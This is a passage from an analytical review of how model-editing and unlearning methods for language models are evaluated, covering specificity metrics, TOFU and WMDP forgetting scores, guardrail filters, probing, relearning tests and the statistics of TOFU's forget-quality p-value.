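Here $k_i$ is the model's internal representation of an edited fact, $m_i$ is the output that would produce the new answer, and $k_j$ represents a background fact that should stay the same. The first sum is small when the edits work. The second, the preservation term or regulariser, is small when the edits hardly affect the background facts. $\lambda$ weights the preservation term, and researchers usually set it to 15,000.

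Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in a single batch at each of five values of $\lambda$. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: candidate comparison | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: KL | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
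| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, weakening the preservation term by a factor of 10,000 lowered the candidate comparison score only from 89.7 to 87.1, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4 to 74.1. Nearly all of the drop in overlap came from the first hundredfold reduction, so the later runs differed less than the full factor suggests.

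Token accuracy on zsRE was lowest for the untouched model and generally rose with less careful editing, the opposite of what a measure of preservation should do. The edits probably taught the model to reply with a bare answer, as zsRE expects, instead of a sentence. Exact match also rose, from 0.2 to about 5, which fits this explanation.

Liu and colleagues summarise the results with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists rank items in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Token accuracy on zsRE has a tau of −0.60 with the strength of preservation, which is moderate disagreement, but they drop the sign and report 0.60, which looks like moderate agreement.

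They conclude that metrics based on reference answers correlate only weakly with preservation strength. That understates how well the candidate comparison ranked the runs on CounterFact, where its tau was 0.87 for Llama, 0.97 for GPT-2 XL and 1.00 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its score also varied much more on Qwen than on Llama, falling from 85.5 to 68.5 over the same five values of $\lambda$. Its near-constant scores on Llama may therefore be due more to that model than to the metric.

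The case against token accuracy is stronger. On zsRE with Qwen, it rose from 38.6 before editing to 46.5, then fell as the preservation term weakened. At $\lambda = 1{,}500$ it was 39.1, close to its pre-edit value, although the model's most likely first token had changed on over 94% of prompts.

### Is preservation strength a fair yardstick?

This experiment assumes that a good specificity metric should follow the size of the preservation term. Liu and colleagues admit that the term doesn't fully determine specificity, but they expect the two to be reasonably well correlated because the term exists to limit drift. The formula partly supports this expectation, since $\Delta$ shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows very large, which would leave the model untouched.

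However, the term applies to internal representations of background facts, not to answers on the test prompts. It also didn't always change as expected. With Qwen on zsRE, its size in the last edited layer peaked at 95.0 at the usual $\lambda$ and fell to 57.6 at the weakest setting. KL divergence didn't follow the expected order perfectly there either, with a tau of 0.73.

The yardstick also favours metrics that count every change, including harmless ones. Liu and colleagues object that exact match marks "MIT" wrong when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". But top-1 overlap also counts a change if an edit makes a model switch from the full name to the abbreviation. Some of the steep fall in overlap on zsRE may come from the model switching to shorter answers that state the same facts.

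More seriously, $\lambda$ also affects how well the edits work. A higher value limits MEMIT's ability to insert the new answers, so the run with the highest $\lambda$ may have kept 95.4% of its first tokens partly because fewer edits worked. The results for the five settings don't include efficacy, so we can't tell how much of this preservation came from failed edits.

Counting the facts the model lost would be a more independent check. An evaluator could take the prompts where the unedited model agreed with the reference, let the edited model answer them freely, and have a judge decide whether each answer still meant the same thing. A metric that rose and fell with this count would be measuring lost knowledge, whereas the preservation term can only show that a metric responds to change.

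### Ranking ten editors

Liu and colleagues also used the metrics to compare ten editing methods, and the choice of metric sometimes reversed the ranking. With Llama on zsRE, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on token accuracy, 45.3 to 43.3, but lost on top-1 overlap, 32.6 to 46.0. RLEdit had a top-1 overlap of 1.65, meaning it changed the first token on almost every prompt, yet its token accuracy was 36.7, within two points of the unedited model's. RLEdit's damage did show up in the candidate comparison on CounterFact, where the score fell from 89.3 to 49.2.

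They argue that a good metric should rank the methods similarly on both datasets. With Llama, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.97 for top-1 overlap and −0.09 for the usual reference-based metrics. But the −0.09 comes from comparing rankings by two different metrics, the candidate comparison on CounterFact and token accuracy on zsRE, which could easily disagree. Exact match, which they used on both datasets, gives a fairer figure of 0.28, still far below 0.97. On GPT-2 XL the gap is smaller, with a tau of 0.10 for exact match and 0.47 for top-1 overlap.

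### The most specific editor barely edits

On CounterFact with Llama, WISE has the highest top-1 overlap of the ten methods, at 97.7, followed by RECT at 76.9. But WISE's efficacy is only 18.0, compared with 96.8 for RECT and 7.6 for the unedited model. WISE closed about 11% of the gap between the unedited model's efficacy and 100, so, like the early editor KE, it preserved other answers largely because it changed very little.

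The same comparison on other models and datasets includes an even clearer case, as well as one with a different cause.

| Model and dataset | Efficacy: untouched | Efficacy: WISE | Efficacy: MEMIT | Top-1 overlap: WISE | Top-1 overlap: MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CounterFact | 7.6 | 18.0 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, zsRE | 38.1 | 40.6 | 92.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen, CounterFact | 13.7 | 13.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
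| Qwen, zsRE | 36.4 | 35.7 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 21.7 | 24.8 | 94.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, zsRE | 23.7 | 9.1 | 81.4 | 0.8 | 70.6 |

With Qwen on CounterFact, WISE raised efficacy by 0.1 points, and its overlap was 99.4, close to the 100 that an editor gets for doing nothing. With GPT-2 XL on zsRE, WISE damaged the model, lowering efficacy and changing nearly every first token.

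WISE can leave unrelated answers completely intact because it keeps the model's original weights. Wang and colleagues copy one of the model's weight matrices and make all edits in the copy. For each prompt, a router measures how differently the two matrices respond. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the model uses the edited copy. Otherwise it uses the original matrix and answers exactly as before. An edit that never triggers the router therefore changes no answers, including the ones it was meant to change.

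But WISE did work in Wang and colleagues' own test. After 1,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, its reliability was 0.77 and its locality 1.00, while the unedited model answered 36% of the questions correctly. The poor results in the later comparison may come from different models, settings or ways of applying the edits, and we can't tell from them whether the router failed or the copy never learned the new facts. Locality can be near 100% whether or not WISE works.

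Wang and colleagues' results for another editor, DEFER, show that a specificity score can improve as an editor fails. Between 100 and 1,000 edits, DEFER's reliability fell from 0.20 to 0.03 while its locality rose from 0.27 to 0.74. The same pattern appears in earlier results from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where an editor called KN raised efficacy on GPT-2 XL only from 22.2 to 28.7 but had the second-best neighbourhood score of eight, at 72.9.

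A reference-based metric can have the same problem, since KN's score came from one. On CounterFact with Llama, though, the metric did score WISE lower than MEMIT (83.4 versus 87.7). Perhaps WISE changed how the model scores the candidate answers without changing its first token, a change that top-1 overlap misses. With any metric, a high specificity score is evidence of careful editing only if the evaluator also shows that the edits took effect.

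### Comparing editors at equal strength

Even when two editors both work, the weaker one may look more specific. Jeong and colleagues checked for this when they tested KLOD, a fine-tuning method that penalises changes to the probabilities of words other than the new answer. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a chosen threshold, normally 0.85.

After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, KLOD had a locality of 44.75, against 1.87 for LocFT-BF, a similar method without KLOD's restraints. Both had a reliability above 99%. But KLOD's generalization was lower, 47.37 against 55.83, so its locality might have been higher only because its edits were weaker.

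Jeong and colleagues then raised the threshold to almost 1. KLOD's generalization rose to 62.35, above LocFT-BF's, and its locality fell to 19.48. Once KLOD's edits were at least as strong as LocFT-BF's by the generalization measure, more than half of its lead in locality disappeared, but it still preserved about ten times as much.

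## Measuring forgetting when the knowledge was absent or is only hidden

An unlearning test checks that a model doesn't give a particular answer, so a model that never learned the answer passes without any unlearning. A model that retains the answer can also pass if something stops the answer from reaching the user.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, scored their model before they tried to make it forget anything. They had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions about little-known people from Wikipedia, so it had just studied the answers it was supposed to lose. They measured forget efficacy as

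$$\text{Forget efficacy} = 1 - \frac{R + P + C}{3}$$

where $R$ is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer, and $C$ is the similarity in meaning between the two answers. The model scored 0.30. Its utility, an average of the same three measures on questions it should still answer, was 0.73, and Bushipaka and colleagues count a final utility close to that value as good. A method that did nothing would therefore score 0.30 for forgetting and meet the utility target exactly.

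The top of the scale is also misleading. Suppose a model that had never read about these people scored 0.35 for overlap, 0.10 for probability and 0.60 for similarity. These numbers are invented, but a fluent wrong answer usually shares some words and meaning with the right one. The model's forget efficacy would be 0.65, so a method that brought the trained model to 0.65 would have fully succeeded. To get close to 1, a model would have to refuse or write something unrelated to the question.

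### Ignorance and guessing

Many unlearning scores are some version of "one minus accuracy". On four-option questions, a model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of $k + (1-k)/4$. Its forgetting score is then

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \tfrac{3}{4}(1-k)$$

A model that knows half the answers scores 37.5% before any unlearning, and a model that knows none scores 75%.

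WMDP is a benchmark of expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's accuracy before and after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal activations on dangerous topics. Subtracting each accuracy from 100 gives these forgetting scores.

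| Subject | Untouched | After RMU | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 36.3 | 68.8 | 75 |
| Cybersecurity | 56.0 | 71.8 | 75 |
| Chemistry | 54.2 | 54.2 | 75 |

In cybersecurity, the untouched model scores only 19 points short of complete ignorance. RMU closes most of that gap, but a reader who saw only its score of 71.8 would credit it with a much larger effect. In chemistry, RMU's score is identical to the untouched model's, so perhaps nobody applied RMU to that subject. Thaker and colleagues report that one of their own methods beat RMU in chemistry by about ten points, but this may only mean that it beat a model that still had all its chemistry knowledge.

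A score well above 75% is suspicious, because a model that picks the right answer less often than chance can probably identify it. A model that could identify every right answer and always picked a different one would score 100%.

### TOFU's fictitious authors

An evaluator can avoid some of this uncertainty by teaching the model the facts it will later have to forget. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because they control the training data, they can also fine-tune a retain model on only the remaining authors.

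The authors had to be fictitious, and facts about them had to be hard to guess. In a first draft, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and repeatedly used words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. A model could have learned these patterns from the retained authors and used them to guess facts about the forgotten ones. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

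Even so, a model that knows nothing about the authors still scores above zero. Maini and colleagues measured word overlap with ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share in the same order (not necessarily side by side), divided by the number of words in the reference answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 before it learned about the authors and 0.985 afterwards. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, went from 0.440 to 0.869.

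One of TOFU's reference answers, "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction," shows where the starting score comes from. The question already contains her name and most of the other words. A model that answered "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, despite getting the only informative part wrong.

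So unlearning can remove about 0.62 of Llama-2-7B's overlap score and 0.43 of Phi-1.5's. The true floor is probably a little higher than these figures imply, because a retain model has learned TOFU's style of answer from the other authors and would reproduce more of the standard phrasing. Maini and colleagues also judge forgetting by the truth ratio, which divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a reworded true one. Their main measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain model's.

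### Requests to forget facts the model never learned

An evaluator using TOFU knows what the model has learned, but someone who asks a company to remove their personal details from a chatbot doesn't. They may list details the model never learned and leave out some that it did learn. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this forget-set misalignment and reproduces it by training a model on only part of TOFU.

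The researchers chose 20 authors as targets and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. They taught the model the answers to two groups, then asked it to forget only one of them. Some forget requests included the third group, which they had never taught it. They also taught the model everything about the other 180 authors as the retain set.

They then ran gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the listed answers less likely. The table shows the probability per token that the model gave to the correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps.

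| Forget request | Known facts in the request | Known facts left out, same authors | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Known facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Known and never-taught facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Adding the never-taught facts to the request barely increased the forgetting of the known ones, but it did much more damage to facts about other authors. After 48 steps, the longer request had lowered the requested known facts only to 0.350, a smaller drop than the shorter request produced, yet the other authors' facts had already fallen to 0.435. The extra damage therefore did not come simply from pushing unlearning further.

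Word overlap showed little of this damage. On the other authors, ROUGE-L was 0.640 after the shorter request and 0.609 after the longer one, a gap of 0.03, while the gap in probability was 0.25. An evaluator who tracked only overlap might conclude that the extra requests were harmless.

The table omits the never-taught facts because Kim and colleagues didn't score them. The model had nothing to forget about these facts, but it would have given fluent, made-up answers to questions about them, so a metric such as one minus ROUGE would have been high from the start. If a forget set contains many such questions, the same unlearning request can both raise the forgetting score and harm the model.

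### Why these requests do damage

Kim and colleagues explain the harm with gradients. Write $g_F$ for the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which is the direction in which changing the weights makes those answers less likely fastest. One step of gradient ascent moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ along $g_F$. The loss on any other set of facts $D$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_D\rangle$$

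The inner product $\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$ is large when both losses rise in the same direction, and close to zero when the two sets depend on different features of the model. In the longer request, half of the facts were known and half were new to the model, so the change in loss on the retain set splits into two parts:

$$\Delta L(\text{retain}) \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{known}},\, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{new}},\, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle$$

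The part from the new facts was much larger throughout the run. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because an update can erase a memorised fact specifically, but can make the answer to an unmemorised one less likely only by weakening more general abilities, which the retained facts also need. The approximation covers only one small step at a time, but the measured probabilities are consistent with its result.

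The shorter request had a different problem. It didn't make the model forget the facts it left out. The probability of those answers fell from 0.996 to 0.624, but the probability for facts about unrelated authors fell almost as far, to 0.658. Nearly all of the drop was therefore general damage, not forgetting that had spread to the rest of each author's life. Kim and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they subtracted the change on the retain set.

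### Finding out what a model knows

To avoid both problems, Kim and colleagues use a method called CONFS, which builds the forget set from the model's own answers. They give the model a person's name, ask several times what it knows, and have GPT-4o break the replies into single facts. If the model says a writer wrote a certain book, they may then ask when the book came out. They turn each fact into a question and sample five answers to it. A separate model estimates how strongly these answers contradict the original claim, and Kim and colleagues discard the question if the average contradiction score is 0.7 or more.

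A false claim stays in the forget set if the model repeats it consistently. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that the model would still output it to a user. An evaluator measuring the removal of training data would need to exclude these claims, because removing the data might not affect them.

CONFS did less damage than two simpler ways of building a forget set without the training data. In one, the model freely wrote questions and answers. The other followed RWKU, a benchmark about celebrities in which the model writes passages about each person.

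| How they built the forget set | Share of facts never taught | Rise in loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 3.53 |
| RWKU's procedure | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 |

The order fits the account of misalignment, but even in CONFS's own forget set, more than half of the facts were ones nobody had taught the model. The generous contradiction threshold may partly explain this.

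Misalignment can't be the only cause of damage. Kim and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU's original questions, which exactly match what the model had learned. The retained answers ended with a probability of 0.331, compared to 0.621 with CONFS. The forgotten answers ended at 0.303 with the original questions and 0.372 with CONFS. If misalignment were the only cause, the original questions should have done the least harm, so other differences, such as the number or wording of the questions, probably matter too.

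An evaluator with a fixed benchmark can use a simpler version of the same idea by asking the model every forget question before unlearning and reporting separately on the ones it answered correctly. Yang and colleagues did the reverse for fact editing, keeping only the questions a model got wrong.

### When only the answers change

Even when the model had learned the facts, a low score after unlearning doesn't prove that they are gone. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the TOFU model to refuse the forget questions. Its word overlap on those questions fell from 0.979 to 0.020, far below the 0.364 of a model never trained on the authors in those questions. The probability per token of the true answers fell only from 0.990 to 0.665, which was more than twice the probability after gradient ascent. The model also refused nearly all other questions, and its overlap on the retained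 authors was 0.021.

Kim and colleagues computed that probability under teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words at each step. A value of 0.665 per token means that the correct words remained fairly likely in that context, which the overlap score could not show. It doesn't mean that the model would give the whole answer two times out of three.

Thaker and colleagues put simple guardrails around models without changing their weights, then ran them through popular unlearning benchmarks. On TOFU, they let the fine-tuned model write its answer, then had a second program withhold the answer if it named any of the authors the model was supposed to forget. With 20 authors to forget, GPT-4 as the checker withheld 92.2% of the answers to forget questions and let through correct answers to 99.5% of the retain questions. An ordinary search for the authors' names scored 92%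 and 100%.

In a later paper, *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the name search on the question as well as the answer. This raised the share of answers withheld to 99.7%, and the one failure was a question-answer pair that contained only an author's surname. The name search is almost perfect unlearning by these accuracy measures, although the underlying model can still recite every answer it was supposed to forget.

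The results on other benchmarks were weaker. For one about Harry Potter, Thaker and colleagues told Llama-2-7B to behave as if it had never heard of the books. This roughly halved the model's familiarity score, but the same instruction cut its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Random guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options.

In one experiment on WMDP, a model screened each question and told the answering model to give a random incorrect answer to any that seemed too advanced for a college exam. Biology accuracy fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, compared with 31.2% for the unlearning method RMU. A filter can therefore do well on a benchmark whose forget questions are all easy to recognize, but this doesn't show that it would do well on every benchmark.

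### Is a filter a kind of unlearning?

Thaker and colleagues accept that the TOFU filter would fail the comparison with a retain model, and they don't claim that their filters erase anything. They focus on what a user can extract, assuming that people reach the model only through a company's service and ask ordinary questions. Under those conditions, a filter and a retrained model might protect someone's address equally well. Thaker and colleagues add that nobody has shown fine-tuning to be more secure, since other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material from fine-tuned models too.

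This is a reasonable position on privacy in a hosted service, but not once anyone else can get the weights, because they can run the model without the filter. It also doesn't cover users who deliberately try to get round the filter, and Thaker and colleagues didn't test such attacks. Anyone reporting an unlearning score therefore needs to state what it measures. A filter is a fair method to include in the comparison if the claim is that users can't obtain the information through the service. But a score that a filter can do well on isn't evidence that the model no longer holds the information.

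### Questions that mix the two sets

Ordinary questions can sometimes expose a filter if they concern the forget set and the retain set together. In *Position*, Thaker and colleagues combined pairs of TOFU questions into single prompts, such as one about a forgotten author from Kazakhstan and a retained author from Ghana. A model that had never been trained on the first author made up an answer about him and named the second author correctly.

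When a prompt contained both a question to forget and one to retain, the unlearned models tended to treat the whole prompt as one kind or the other. A model trained to refuse turned down both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget questions and then corrupts the model's input, sometimes answered both correctly, including the one it was supposed to suppress. More often, both methods refused the entire prompt. Gradient ascent, which usually looks cruder, answered the retained question about equally well whether or not the prompt also contained the forgotten one.

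They found a similar weakness in RMU. They took multiple-choice questions that the model should still be able to answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in RMU's unlearning data. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by nearly 30% in college biology. So RMU seems to have taught the model to perform badly whenever certain words appear, which is closer to a filter inside the weights than to the absence of knowledge. This experiment doesn't show whether the dangerous facts are still there, though, because a model could have lost them and also react badly to the word.

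### Looking inside the model

A more direct test is to look for the missing knowledge in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Gao, Unal and colleagues did this with image classifiers, which are simpler than language models, in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026). The last layer of such a network assigns a label, such as "airplane", based on the features the earlier layers compute. To make a network forget airplanes, researchers try to reduce its accuracy on airplane pictures to zero while keeping its accuracy on everything else.

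Gao and colleagues first showed that a network can appear to forget a class without any change to its features. They applied several unlearning methods to the last layer only, so the earlier layers kept everything they had learned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training the last layer on random labels brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 93.4% on the others, slightly better than when the same method could change the whole network.

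They then tested networks in which the methods could change every layer. They froze the features and trained a new last layer, known as a linear probe, on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. If the probe can recognise airplanes, the features still distinguish airplanes from other things. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes in per cent, with one of ten classes forgotten in CIFAR-10 and 20 of 200 in Tiny-ImageNet.

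| Network | CIFAR-10: own answers | CIFAR-10: probe | Tiny-ImageNet: own answers | Tiny-ImageNet: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Trained without the forgotten classes | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 1.0 | 57.8 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 5.5 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 54.7 |

The second row shows that the probe scores 77.4% even on a network trained without any airplanes. Features learned from ships, birds and trucks are enough to tell airplanes apart once the last layer is trained on some examples. Without that row, all three methods would seem to have failed, because the probe recovers most of the original accuracy after each one.

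On CIFAR-10, then, only the random-label network retains clearly more information about the class than a network that never learned it, and SCRUB and NegGrad+ retain slightly less. The evidence of hidden knowledge is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where all three score at least 24 points above the network trained without those classes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network does well on the probe, and propose methods that push the features below that level. Going below it may be useful for blocking dangerous abilities, but it isn't needed to remove the data's influence, since the retrained network never saw the data.

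They leave language models to future work. A probe for a person's birthplace would raise the same difficulty, because a model's representation of the person's name might contain clues to their country even if the model was never trained on text about them.

### Retraining a model to see what comes back

With language models, researchers more often look for hidden knowledge by training the unlearned model a little on other material. If the answers come back, the model probably never lost them. In Deeb and Roger's version of this test, they retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about other facts from the same set that can't be inferred from the first group. The models recovered much of their lost accuracy on those other facts.

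Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an example from Łucki and colleagues. A model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterward, not far above chance. Further training on five samples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%.

Feng and colleagues object, however, that such tests can teach a model what they are supposed to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the authors profiled in TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it had nothing to recover, yet its accuracy on questions about other authors improved considerably. The authors' lives are supposed to be unrelated, so the model must have picked up some regularity in the dataset, perhaps in how the wrong options were written.

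Feng and colleagues make a similar point about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had also searched for a 100-token string that would bring back forgotten answers when placed before a question, and reached nearly 55% on the biology test. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions require about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the string could hold the answers itself.

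The string may have room for the answers without containing them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it isn't obvious how the answers to more than a thousand others could have got in. To show that a string can carry answers, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised it, then used that copy to find a string. Placing this string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have supplied new information, as they conclude, or it may have helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

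Their objection is strongest for TOFU, where they showed the effect in a model that had never learned the facts. It explains much less of the recovery after RMU. A rise from 29.9% to 62.4% means about 400 more correct answers, and five samples can't have taught the model that much biology. The samples could have taught it to respond normally to biology questions again, but that would have helped only if the model still had the answers or could work them out from clues in the wording.

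Retraining may restore less knowledge than it seems to, though. Feng and colleagues scored retrained models both by the letter they chose and by the probability they assigned to the full text of each option. The letter scores returned to about their original level, but the text scores did not, particularly for models unlearned with a method called NPO. A model that can pick the right letter again may therefore still be unable to explain the answer.

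### Retraining a model that never knew

The best way to tell whether retraining recovered hidden knowledge or taught the facts anew is to give the same retraining to a retain model, which never learned them. Suppose an unlearned model and a retain model both start at 30% on the forget questions, and identical retraining raises the unlearned model to 62% and the retain model to 40%. New learning probably accounts for about 10 points of the unlearned model's gain, and the other 22 are evidence of knowledge that unlearning had left in place. If both models reached 62%, the result would not show whether the unlearned model had any hidden knowledge.

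TOFU provides a retain model for this purpose. WMDP doesn't, and training a copy of the tested model from scratch without the relevant biology would usually cost too much. Without a retain model, an evaluator can follow Deeb and Roger and retrain on facts that reveal nothing about the test questions, but should check that the facts really are unrelated, because those about TOFU's fictional authors turned out to be related.

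When retraining recovers nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues found that recovery usually took fewer samples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data, for example when both were multiple-choice questions. A short retraining run on text in a different format could therefore fail to recover hidden knowledge, making it seem that the unlearning method had removed knowledge it had only hidden.

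## Unlearning scores that treat an undetected difference as success

TOFU measures forget quality with the p-value from a test that compares an unlearned model with a retain model. Researchers usually count an unlearning method as successful if the test finds no difference, so a method can pass because it worked, or because it failed and the test had too little data to detect the difference.

### From answers to a p-value

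Maini and colleagues start by computing the truth ratio for every question in the forget set. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer once and writes five false answers that follow the same template. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the reworded answer ends in "Historical Fiction" and a false one ends in "Romance". If $\tilde a$ is the reworded true answer, $\hat a$ a false one and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer, the truth ratio for question $q$ is

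$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for answer length. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the false ones an average of 0.3. Its truth ratio is 0.5, whereas a model that can't distinguish the true answer from the false ones would score around 1. The metric uses a reworded true answer because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording.

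Each model now has one ratio per question. Let $F_U(r)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $r$, and $F_R(r)$ the same share for the retain model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_U(r) - F_R(r) \right|$$

For example, suppose 30 of 40 questions have a ratio of 0.6 or less with the unlearned model, but 20 do with the retain model. The gap at $r = 0.6$ is 0.25, so $D = 0.25$ if no other value of $r$ gives a larger gap.

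The p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When both models answer the same number of questions, $n$, the formula in the TOFU paper reduces to

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

This approximation is good for small p-values and too high for large ones. TOFU has three forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions (1%, 5% and 10% of its total). The same distance gives very different results on each.

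| Questions | p when D = 0.25 | Result at the 0.05 threshold | Largest D that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.16 | Pass | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.000007 | Fail | 0.135 |
| 400 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Fail | 0.095 |

### Why a high p-value is weak evidence

Maini and colleagues describe forget quality as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same. A p-value can't provide that confidence, because its calculation assumes that they are the same. A low p-value is evidence against that assumption, but a high one means only that the data are compatible with it, and they may be just as compatible with a sizeable difference.

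A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. With 40 questions, the power is low unless the difference is large. The 40 questions also concern only two authors, so they contain less independent information than 40 questions about 40 people would.

The 0.05 threshold is also generous because the test assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. If one model assigns a high probability to a false answer, the other often will too, which probably makes a true retain model fail less often than the nominal 5%. When Maini and colleagues compared retain models with each other, every p-value was at least 0.77, so a method that passes with 0.06 is much easier to tell from the reference than another retain model would be.

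### What untouched models score

An untouched TOFU model, fine-tuned on all 200 authors, does fail the test, even with 40 questions. The table gives published p-values from Maini and colleagues and from *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026). The distances in brackets are calculated from those p-values using the exact form of the test.

| Untouched model | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
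|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (Maini) | 0.0005 (0.45) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.41) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ (0.38) |
| Llama-2-7B (Koh) | 0.0013 (0.43) | 1 × 10⁻¹³ (0.39) | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ (0.38) |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Koh) | 0.0013 (0.43) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ (0.38) | 2 × 10⁻²¹ (0.35) |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Koh) | 0.014 (0.35) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ (0.40) | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ (0.39) |

The top-right p-value fits a test on 300 questions better than one on 400, so Maini and colleagues may have used only part of the largest split.

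Forget quality therefore avoids the most basic fault in this field, because an unchanged model doesn't pass. But the distances are similar on all three splits, while the p-values fall by 15 to 26 orders of magnitude, almost entirely because the number of questions increases.

The number of questions also determines how much a method has to reduce the distance to pass. On the 1% split, the untouched Llama-3.2-3B starts at a distance of 0.35 and would pass at 0.30, so a method has to reduce the distance by only a seventh. On the 10% split, a method has to reduce it from 0.39 to 0.095, or by about three-quarters.

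### How often unlearning methods pass

In the original 2024 experiments, all four baseline methods failed the small split, with p-values below the 0.05 threshold. The p-values were below 0.001 with Phi-1.5 and at most 0.01 with Llama-2-7B. Doubling the training from five passes to ten didn't bring any method up to the threshold on Phi-1.5.

By 2026, Koh and colleagues had tested eight methods on three models, giving 24 combinations for each split. They report that 22 of the 24 passed on the 1% split, 15 on the 5% split and 5 on the 10% split. They call the 1% split an "easier regime" because a method needs to change the model less to reach a good score.

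They may be right that two authors are easier to forget than 20, but more methods would also pass a test with a tenth of the questions even if the task were equally hard. The p-values alone can't separate these explanations. The distances help, though they are noisy on the smallest split.

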